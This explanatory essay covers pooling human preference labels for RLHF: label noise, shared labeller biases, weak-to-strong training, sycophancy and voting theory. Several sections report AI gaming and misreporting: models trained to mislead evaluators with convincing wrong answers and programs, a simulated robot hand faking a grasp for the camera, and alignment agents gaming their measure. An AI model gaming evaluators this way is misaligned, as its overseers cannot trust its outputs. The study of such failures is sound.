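Developers have a reason to accept single labels, since on a fixed budget, collecting three labels for each comparison means a third as many comparisons. Coyne recounts that Anthropic chose quantity in 2022. It banned a few labellers whose work was very poor but did not select the rest by how well they agreed. The researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller, carefully checked dataset.

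### Why a model can beat its labellers

Labellers can correct one another's mistakes even if no two of them judge the same comparison, because the reward model pools their labels. Suppose 25 comparisons each involve an output with the same kind of arithmetic slip. For each comparison, the developer randomly picks one of the three labellers from the first example, and each label has a 74% chance of being right. About six or seven labels will be wrong.

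A model that memorised every comparison would reproduce those errors, but one that learns a single effect of such slips on the score has to fit all 25 labels at once. The effect it learns will have the sign that most of those labels imply. A majority of 25 such labels is right 99.6% of the time, so on new comparisons of this kind the model is more accurate than even the best labeller, who is right 95% of the time.

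This depends on the model treating the right cases as similar, and systematic mistakes would survive the averaging.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). They trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. About 11% of the labels were right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing, yet the best network recognised 91% of new digits. A network that sorted photographs into ten categories was right 85% of the time when trained with ten random labels for every correct one.

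The networks also coped when errors favoured particular wrong answers, as long as the correct label remained the most common by a small margin. But they needed far more data as the noise increased. Reaching 90% accuracy on digits took about 2,000 correctly labelled images with ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 with fifty. Counting the random labels, the total rose from 22,000 labels to 510,000. Five times the noise therefore required about 23 times as many labels, close to the 25 times (five squared) that the example with careless labellers would predict.

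### Chess models that outplay their sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked whether a model that only imitates people can outplay all of them. They trained models to predict the next move using only online chess games by players below a certain rating, then measured the models' strength against a chess program.

| Highest-rated player in the training data | Model's rating |
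|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No better than its sources |

The first two models reached these ratings only when they nearly always played the move they gave the highest probability. Zhang and colleagues prove that this step is necessary in their setting. A model that exactly copies its sources' mix of moves, including the blunders, performs at their average level, so it can't beat the best of them. Choosing the most probable move amounts to playing the move that wins a vote among the players.

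Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. In games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, voting raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonable moves and then blunder, each at a different moment.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because the players in its training data were too alike. In common positions, they differed less in their choice of move than players in the weaker groups did.

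In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation with simulated experts whose errors were independent by design. They invented a large collection of facts and gave each expert the right version of only 20% of them. A small language model trained on texts by 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

That result depends on having many possible wrong answers, so that errors are spread among them while correct answers agree. A preference label has only two possible values, so all the wrong labels agree too, and labellers who were right 20% of the time on a comparison would teach a model the wrong answer.

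Abreu and colleagues describe another way for a model to outperform every source it learned from, without relying on errors cancelling out. If people write more about the subjects they know, the training data contain more good answers than bad ones on each subject, even though most people would answer badly if asked. Labellers could produce a similar effect if they were free to skip comparisons outside their expertise.

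### Strong models with weak teachers

A model may also outdo its labellers because it already knows more than they do. In 2023, OpenAI researchers studied this by using a small language model as the labeller for a much larger one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured how much of the difference between the two the large model recovered:

share recovered = (student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher)

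The ceiling is the large model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the student's accuracy is 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

Student models nearly always outperformed the weaker models that labelled their training data. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap between that model's performance and GPT-4's performance when trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers. On predicting the human choices used to train ChatGPT's reward model, the task closest to preference labelling, students usually recovered only about 10%.

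This involves more than averaging, because a student that fitted a single teacher perfectly would copy every mistake. Burns and colleagues found that students did begin to copy mistakes as training went on. When the gap between student and teacher was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes, in theory, that the teacher must be fairly accurate, with confidence that matches its accuracy, and that the student must not train on the teacher's labels for too long.

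AI systems have since improved the methods. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent a week on the problem with two small Alibaba models and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked largely on their own for another five days and raised this to 97%, for about $18,000. But Anthropic reports that the agents sometimes gamed the measure in unexpected ways, and according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement disappeared in production.

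Reward models show a similar weakness when the data change. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained large reward models (students) on labels from small ones (teachers), then tested them on other collections of human preferences, with different prompts and labellers. Students that beat their teachers on data like their training data often lost much of that advantage on the other collections. They reduced the problem by keeping each student's internal representations close to those it had before training. Even so, one student beat its teacher by 0.3 percentage points on the dataset it was trained on and by 4.7 on a second, but fell 2.6 points behind it on a third.

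## Pooling preference labels when labellers make the same mistakes

Collecting more labels doesn't help on comparisons where most labellers prefer the worse output.

Suppose labellers judge alone and are right 80% of the time on four fifths of comparisons. On the remaining fifth, the worse output has some appeal that misleads most people, and labellers are right only 30% of the time. Each labeller is then right 70% of the time overall. The table shows how often a majority is right.

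| Labellers | Easier comparisons | Misleading comparisons | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 78.6% |
| 13 | 99.3% | 6.2% | 80.7% |
| 25 | Almost 100% | 1.7% | 80.3% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

On the misleading fifth of comparisons, a very large pool is always wrong, although each member alone would be right 30% of the time. The pool's accuracy on those comparisons is therefore bounded by its weakest member's, even though the pool is more accurate than every member overall.

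Accuracy peaks at 13 labellers and then sinks towards 80%, because by then there is little left to gain on the easier comparisons. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, derive the best number of votes for such a mixture. If a share α of questions is easy, and a voter is right with probability p₁ on those and p₂ on the rest, then

best number = 2 × log[α/(1−α) × (2p₁−1)/(1−2p₂)] / log[p₂(1−p₂)/(p₁(1−p₁))]

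which is 13.2 here. They saw the same rise and fall when they put benchmark questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 many times and took the most common answer.

*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that, with unlimited votes, accuracy equals the share of questions on which a single vote is right more than half the time. A developer can't work out that share from the labellers' average accuracy. Even two labels for each of many comparisons with known answers leave it uncertain. In this example, Liu's formulas would put accuracy between 72% and 79% with three labels, but anywhere from 50% to 100% with unlimited labels.

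Shared mistakes also distort methods that rate labellers by how often they agree. Two labellers in the example agree 66% of the time. If their errors were independent, that rate would imply that each is right 78% of the time instead of 70%. An expert who is right 90% of the time on both kinds of comparison would also agree with each colleague 66% of the time, so these methods would rate the expert no higher than the others. The expert agrees with colleagues more often than they agree with each other on the easier comparisons and less often on the misleading ones, and the two differences cancel out.

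### Flattering and confident answers

A preference for answers that agree with the user is the best-known candidate for a mistake that labellers share. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis by Sharma and colleagues of HH-RLHF, a public set of preference labels from Anthropic. Labellers were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and training a model to score higher on a reward model sometimes made it less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

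Newer work suggests that the labels themselves are biased only slightly towards agreeing with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines HH-RLHF and two other datasets with a method that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate, so labellers who preferred agreement in those cases were not making a mistake.

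Labellers also seem to favour confident answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews research which found that people who label preference data are biased against expressions of uncertainty and catch fewer factual errors in assertive answers. Reward models trained on such data can score a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one.

Replacing people with AI judges could make this problem worse. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people favoured the more sycophantic response about half the time, while AI judges did so about 75% to 85% of the time.

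### How training amplifies a small preference

A slight bias in the labels can greatly change the trained model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the standard formula for RLHF, in which training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(strength × score) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. The strength is how hard the developer pushes the model towards high scores.

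Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained model agrees with it in 30% of its responses. If labellers prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model scores it log(1.5) higher than a correction. At a strength of 5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5⁵, or 7.6, so the trained model agrees 76% of the time. If labellers had instead preferred the correction 60% of the time, training would have exaggerated that preference too, and agreement would have fallen to about 5%.

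However, the reward can favour correction even if labellers prefer agreement in most comparisons, because its direction depends on the average log-odds. A few blatant errors that nearly everyone rejects can outweigh many mild preferences. If labellers chose agreement 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but rejected it 99% of the time in the tenth, the reward would on average favour correction.

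Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score responses to factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, when the researchers generated several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of responses. It fell on the others.

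These questions all contained a planted error, so the figure isn't an estimate for ordinary conversations. It does suggest that misleading comparisons like those in the example above occur in practice, though the reward models still favoured the truth in most cases. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, since that person may share the misconception.

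### Models that convince evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can teach a model to exploit human weaknesses. One model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models for this task, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. Another model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests.

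People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgments.

| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
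| Stories, specialised reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs became more convincing but hardly any more correct. With the specialised reward, evaluators did worse than chance. If each evaluator had a 58.5% chance of being wrong on each question, independently of the others, a majority of three would be wrong 62.6% of the time.

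Evaluators who test programs with similar simple inputs will tend to miss the same bugs. In a pilot, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program. After training, the model produced some faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators wrote.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that flaws in the experiment probably exaggerated the effect. During training, the software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions had no answer in the remaining text, and the reward models weren't given the stories. The model therefore had little opportunity to learn to answer correctly and learned to sound convincing instead. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, full stories and a newer model that reasoned before answering, its accuracy rose from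 49% to 72%.

Chandna and colleagues object to how Wen and colleagues trained their model, but this doesn't change the finding that people approved more wrong answers from the trained model. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with human evaluators and current models, so the size of the effect today is unknown.

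### Inconsistent labellers

Labellers may also lean in one direction because some have no settled opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found one person who had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions.

Their main analysis uses PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. For each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they divided the variation in the person's ratings within that theme by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the ratings varied about as much within the theme as in a random set.

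The more consistent half of the labellers gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If inconsistency were only random error around a common judgement, the two halves would have given similar averages. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated small panels by drawing five labellers at a time and calling a request harmful if most of them rated it above 50. On 17 of the 150 requests (11%), panels of consistent labellers reached the opposite verdict to panels drawn from all labellers. Panels of inconsistent labellers did so on 11 requests. The paper's main figure of 18.6% seems to add the two counts. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since a new sample of labellers can change the verdict on a borderline request.

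Two pairs of similarly worded requests illustrate the difference between noise and tilt. The researchers judged the two requests in each pair to be essentially the same. One pair asked how to find security flaws in an app. About 22% of labellers rated the two versions more than 30 points apart, but the differences cancelled out, leaving averages of 48.2 and 49.3. The other pair asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Here 24% of labellers rated the versions more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Adding labellers would not close that gap, because the wording shifted their ratings in the same direction.

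It is unclear whether the consistent labellers are the more competent ones. *PluriHarms* has no correct answers, and Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) told people to rate requests by their own values. They also deliberately included requests of varying severity. A labeller who rates every self-harm request 90 therefore looks very consistent, while one who rates mild requests 20 and serious ones 90 looks erratic despite drawing finer distinctions.

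The labellers' backgrounds don't settle the question either. Li and colleagues found that more educated people gave lower harm ratings, which might suggest that the permissive labellers are more competent. But they also found that people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, which might suggest the opposite. Ghafouri and colleagues found that neither trait predicted inconsistency. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same people comparisons with known answers and checking whether the consistent ones are right more often. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether filtering labellers this way produces better reward models.

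### Random noise or regular errors

Researchers disagree about how much labellers' mistakes harm a trained model. Some expect little harm, pointing to digit-recognition networks that learned well from a hundred random labels for every correct one. Others reply that human mistakes follow regular patterns, which a capable model can learn and exploit. In a 2017 experiment, people judged video clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The system learned to hold the hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

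Both sides can be right about their own evidence, because the digit networks needed the correct label to be the most common one, and in the example's misleading comparisons it isn't.

What a reward model learns then depends on whether it can distinguish the misleading cases from the easier ones. Suppose the misleading cases are confidently worded answers that contain an arithmetic slip, and the easier cases contain the same slip in plain wording. A reward model that detects only the slip learns that slips are bad everywhere, because 70% of the labels are right. One that also detects the tone learns that slips are bad in plain answers but acceptable in confident ones. This second model predicts the labellers' choices better but is wrong about the answers more often. Training a language model with it will push the language model towards confident answers that contain slips.

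Optimists also argue that developers start from a model that has already learned a great deal from human writing and limit how far RLHF can move it, which should rule out the most extreme ways of gaming approval. In a 2020 experiment on summarising text, people's opinion of the summaries improved with a little optimisation but fell when the model moved too far from its starting point. Pessimists add that training on so much human writing also makes a model better at predicting what fools people.

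*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) compared patterns of error by reversing some of the labels in HH-RLHF before training small reward models. With 30% of labels reversed at random, the smaller of two models still predicted more than 61% of preferences correctly. When Wu instead chose which 30% to reverse, reversing the closest comparisons nearly eliminated the difference in score between preferred and rejected responses, while reversing the clearest ones left it largely intact.

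This supports the pessimists on one point, that the damage depends on more than the number of errors. But regularity doesn't fully explain the damage, because both chosen sets were equally regular and one did far less harm. Wu also treated the original labels as correct, although they contain labellers' mistakes.

A more decisive experiment would use comparisons that several ordinary labellers and careful experts have all judged. Researchers could train some reward models on the ordinary labels and others on expert labels with the same number of errors added at random. If both kinds of reward model produced equally good language models, even as the models became more capable and the optimisation stronger, the optimists would be right. A widening gap would favour the pessimists. Researchers could also use the expert judgements to measure how often most labellers prefer the worse output, which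 sets the limit on pooling.

### Letting labellers check each other's reasons

When labellers judge alone, a majority vote discards many correct answers. In the example, 66% of the misleading comparisons get a correct label from at least one of the three labellers, but only 22% get one from the majority.

Suppose the three could read each other's reasons once and then vote again. If a labeller who is wrong and has a correct colleague switches to the right answer 45% of the time, close to the rate measured for written arguments about logic puzzles, the majority is right on 87.5% of all comparisons. Labellers voting alone peak at 80.7%, however many there are. A switching rate of about 16% would be enough to pass that peak, provided nobody abandons a right answer. But if labellers accept wrong reasons as readily as right ones, accuracy falls to 67%, below a single labeller's 70%.

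Discussion has helped labellers on tasks with correct answers. In 2019 Quanze Chen and colleagues tested Cicero, a system in which online workers who disagreed argued their cases in a live chat. It raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points when workers identified relationships stated in a text, compared with 6.8 points for an earlier system that allowed only limited exchanges. The gain may not carry over to preference labels, because it is often harder to show that a preference label is correct.

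The reasons labellers give may not be the ones that led to their choice. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of AI responses and sometimes showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice the swap 91% of the time, and many then defended the rejected response. One person praised it as "specific and accurate", despite its factual errors. Asking for reasons before people choose might avoid some of this.

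Expert labellers are another remedy. A single expert who is right 90% of the time on both kinds of comparison would beat any number of the ordinary labellers in the example. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions one team that relied on a "super group" of labellers who agreed closely with experts. Selecting labellers this way avoids rating them by their agreement with each other, but it passes on any mistakes the experts share.

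AI systems can also supply the missing criticism. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read critiques written by a model. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they hadn't read. They were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after reading a debate between two AI models that could quote the text.

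Such help can also mislead. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2024 that their model caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers. But it described some bugs that didn't exist, which could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. Wen and colleagues note that Saunders's team tested its critiques on subtle, misleading errors, but that most other research on such aids has not done this.

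## Pooling preference labels when labellers want different things

Calling one labeller weaker than another assumes that labels can be wrong. But two labellers who want different things from a model can disagree even when each reports their own preference perfectly, and in that case neither is the weakest member. A developer therefore has to decide what counts as a wrong label before weighting labellers by competence.

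### When competence weights make sense

Coyne describes three roles for labellers: extending the designers' judgement, giving evidence, and exercising authority of their own. What makes a label wrong depends on which role they have. The table uses Coyne's example tasks and splits the evidence role into two kinds.

| Role | Example | A label is wrong if | Weight by competence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | The designers would disagree | Yes, by agreement with the designers |
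| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | It gets the dose wrong | Yes, by accuracy |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | It misreports those views | Only if labellers predict what others think |
| Authority | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | No label is wrong | No |

OpenAI sided with the designers in a 2022 project. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they treated less than 75% agreement with them as a reason to reject a labelling applicant. Choosing labellers this way would make no sense for the election question. There is a fact about who won, but the labellers are deciding whether the model should state it, and Coyne argues that the public should have a binding say in that decision.

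When labellers judge offensiveness, the wording of the question matters. Someone who gives an unusual answer to "Do you find this offensive?" may be reporting their own view accurately, so the developer needs a representative sample and should record how the answers split. Labellers can be wrong about "Would most people find this offensive?", and some will answer more accurately than others.

Instructions often leave the labellers' role unclear. OpenAI's labellers had to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but they could have judged this by company policy, their own values or the community's values. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why labellers often agree so little. He recommends collecting separate labels for each quality, with different labellers and a different pooling rule for each. Someone must still decide how much each quality counts in the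 final score, but Coyne replies that training a single reward model already involves that decision implicitly.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 100 labellers compare two answers that are identical except that A contains a joke. The joke slightly pleases 55 of them and insults the other 45. Their satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1, is:

| | 55 labellers | 45 labellers | Average |
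|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (joke) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.375 |
| Answer B (no joke) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.68 |

If everyone picks the answer they like better, A wins by 55 to 45, although B gives 81% more satisfaction on average. A reward model fitted to these labels scores A higher by log(55/45), or 0.20. The scores would be the same if all 100 people wanted A and 45 had clicked B by mistake. Training then exaggerates the difference, as it does with flattery. A model that starts out equally likely to give either answer would include the joke 73% of the time at a training strength of 5, and 98% of the time at 20.

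However, people who barely care may choose less reliably. Suppose each labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model, with their own satisfaction in place of the scores and the same β multiplying everyone's satisfaction. With β at 5, the 55 labellers who mildly prefer A pick it only 62% of the time, while the other 45 pick B 98% of the time, so A wins 35% of comparisons. A wins a majority only when β exceeds about 23, at which point those 55 labellers pick it more than 90% of the time. Randomness in the labels here gives the developer information about how much people care, although it makes a correct answer harder to find when there is one.

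Average satisfaction is a disputable target because it requires comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends it with a theorem that derives averaging from widely accepted axioms. But it acknowledges that the theorem is about preferences over gambles, while the paper's model deals with definite outcomes.

### Majorities and unanimous preferences

With three or more outputs, a reward model may not follow the majority even if everyone chooses reliably. If labellers compare every pair equally often and the model can give each output any score, it ranks outputs by the share of comparisons they win, which is a voting rule called the Borda count.

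Suppose three labellers rank A first, B second and C third, and two rank B first, C second and A third. A beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 70% of its comparisons because all five labellers prefer it to C, so the reward model ranks B first. This isn't obviously a mistake, since two labellers rank A last and none of them rank B last.

Ignoring a unanimous preference is harder to defend. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that standard reward fitting can do this when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the output. Reward fitting can also fail to return a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, even when the reward model could express one. Both results cover the Bradley–Terry model and, apart from trivial cases, every other method that minimises a convex penalty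 for disagreeing with labellers.

The proof uses two abstract features, which we can call detail and warmth. Most labellers like detail and care a great deal about warmth. The rest dislike detail and don't care about warmth. Suppose two answers are nearly identical, but one is slightly warmer and slightly less detailed. Everyone prefers the warmer answer, the majority because it is warmer and the minority because it is less detailed. But the two groups disagree on other comparisons in the data, and fitting the model to those produces a compromise that rewards detail and gives warmth almost no weight. The model therefore ranks the answer everyone prefers below the other one.

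Ge and colleagues also design a rule that avoids both failures. It ranks outputs by how many others they beat by majority vote, as far as the features allow, and never overrides a unanimous preference. They stress that their results are theoretical. If a reward model can score every output freely, standard fitting does respect unanimous preferences. Real reward models fall between this case and a model with fixed features, because they learn their features as well as the weights.

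### How far RLHF can fall short of the best average

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss in average satisfaction. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction that any permitted model could give to the average that the trained model gives. A method with a distortion of 2 can lose half the achievable satisfaction. As in the joke example, they assume that satisfaction lies between 0 and 1 and that each labeller follows a Bradley–Terry model with a common β. They also assume unlimited labellers, so the losses don't come from too little data.

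If each labeller makes one comparison and there are many possible outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion below

β/2 × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

To see why, suppose β is 5 and 20% of labellers get a satisfaction of 1 from output A and 0 from everything else, while the other 80% get 0 from A and 0.1 from everything else. A beats any other output almost exactly half the time, because the minority nearly always picks it and the majority doesn't care enough to reject it reliably. The other outputs also tie with each other, so nobody can tell from the labels which output is A, although it gives an average satisfaction of 0.20 and the others give 0.08. If each labeller made several comparisons and the developer recorded who made which, patterns in their choices might reveal A.

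The table compares this unavoidable distortion with the upper limit that Gölz and colleagues prove on RLHF's distortion when training can change the model freely. RLHF's worst case lies between the two.

| β | Chance of choosing an output that is better by 0.2 | Unavoidable distortion | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 73% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 88% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

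An alternative called Nash learning does no worse than the unavoidable figure. It looks for a mix of outputs that no other permitted mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons.

In practice developers limit how far training can move a model, and RLHF's worst case then grows exponentially with β. Suppose most labellers love output C, slightly like A and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority loves only B. Suppose also that nearly all comparisons are between C and either A or B. Both A and B usually lose, but B can lose slightly less often because its few supporters always choose it, so the reward model scores B above A. That error would be harmless if the model could produce C. But if it almost never produced C before training, and the limit prevents a large change, training can only shift it between A and B, and it ends up producing B, which almost nobody wants.

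Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that this exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the outputs labellers compare and those the model produces before training. Without a mismatch, RLHF with capped scores achieves the best possible distortion up to a constant factor. With one, distortion in a representative case grows roughly as β × B, where B is an upper limit on the natural logarithm of the ratio between an output's frequencies in the two collections. If no output is more than 100 times as common in one collection as in the other, B is 4.6. According to the paper, the loss is therefore relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers can reduce the mismatch by having labellers compare the model's own recent outputs.

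### Majority consistency with one label per comparison

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer another defence of reward fitting in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They prove that in the common case of one label per comparison, reward fitting ranks first any output that beats all the others, and recovers any ranking that agrees with every label.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because one person's label then counts as the majority on each comparison. Suppose we take the example with five labellers and choose one at random for each pair. A wins both its comparisons only 36% of the time, so the reward model often fails to put A first, although most labellers prefer A to each alternative. B comes first 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three get the same score.

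Xiao and colleagues call the consistency "largely incidental" and attribute it to the cost of labels. If several people label each comparison, they suggest training on the majority's choice alone. When the reward model can score outputs freely, this method ranks them by how many others they beat, and it respects both majorities and unanimous preferences. But it treats a vote of 55 to 45 like a vote of 100 to 0, so the joke would stay in. For such cases, they also propose aiming to produce each answer as often as people prefer it. Including the joke 55% of the time would give an average satisfaction of 0.51, which is better than always including it but worse than always leaving it out.

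### Different outputs for different people

A service that knows something about its users can give them different answers. In the joke example, giving A to the 55 people who like it and B to the rest would raise average satisfaction to 0.735. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the distortion bounds to this setting. Its method needs only one comparison per person. With enough data, it reduces distortion to the unavoidable level for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. Each group's distortion is measured against the best single mix of outputs for its members. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite output that the model may produce, the group's distortion approaches 1.

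In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, the method's average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Both figures are far smaller than the worst cases in the theory, though choosing among four coffees is much simpler than training a language model. The method also requires the developer to list the groups in advance and know who belongs to them.

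### Dissenters mistaken for bad labellers

Methods that weight labellers by agreement can reduce a minority's influence without anyone intending it. Suppose a labeller applies a different but defensible standard without error, and so rejects the majority's answer on 30% of comparisons. Dawid and Skene's method would estimate this person's competence at about 70%. Their log-odds weight would then be 0.85, compared with 2.94 for someone who matches the majority 95% of the time, so their vote would count less than a third as much.

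Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common ways of finding spammers, people who answer without doing the task. They used ratings of harmful language by 123 people and survey answers from 207 online workers, in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers. The methods often removed genuine labellers who disagreed with the rest. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of people, although 15% to 19% were spammers. Removing more people moved the average label away from what the genuine labellers thought. Most spammers were hard to distinguish from other labellers, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. Someone who always gives the most common answer can agree with colleagues more often than a thoughtful dissenter.

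The opposite policy, treating every disagreement as a difference in values, preserves mistakes. If 30% of labellers misread a medication dose, a model that faithfully reflected their split would give the wrong dose 30% of the time. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes reflecting the split this way for questions without a shared standard, by training several reward models so that the share favouring each output matches the share of labellers who prefer it. The method can also remove reward models that disagree with the population unusually often, but this could discard a minority's values as easily as a mistake.

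### Telling error from disagreement

Most disagreement in preference data may not be due to error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 in which labellers disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Such figures depend on what counts as an error. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats logically inconsistent labels as errors, and treats disagreement as real when labellers agree on which output is better but grade the outputs differently. These categories leave out the hardest case, in which sensible people prefer opposite outputs.

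Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, estimate labellers' competence separately from their group's opinions. Their statistical model allows each group to have its own correct answer, and gives each labeller a probability of answering carelessly. A minority member who often differs from the majority but agrees with the rest of the minority therefore keeps a high competence rating. They simulated 150 labellers, a fifth of them in a minority with its own opinions on some questions. The model's estimates correlated with the labellers' true competence at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for a standard method that assumes one correct answer for everybody.

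The method requires data on which group each labeller belongs to, and it assumes that each group has a single opinion. It also can't detect a mistake that a whole group shares, because it would record the mistake as the group's correct answer.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, looked for valid answers that pooling would discard. For example, the year of Malaysia's independence can reasonably be given as 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Twenty Malaysians judged three responses to each of 107 prompts on local topics, with three people marking each response as acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so choosing a single winner would discard at least one that most of its judges accepted.

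That figure alone is weak evidence of coexisting points of view. People accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. Their written reasons are better evidence, because Chua and colleagues found that some of the discarded responses reflected coherent local or cultural views. A reward model can give two acceptable answers similarly high scores, but Chua and colleagues point out that a lower score could mean an answer is either invalid or merely less popular.

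Expert labellers can also want different things. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts who tested the safety of mental-health AI disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies, and averaging their ratings could not reconcile these.

Asking labellers for their reasons may work better than counting agreements. Ivey and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Weber-Genzel and others that collects and evaluates labellers' explanations to find errors. A labeller who rejected the joke because they misread it would probably change their label once a colleague pointed this out, but one who found it insulting could understand why others liked it and still prefer the answer without it.
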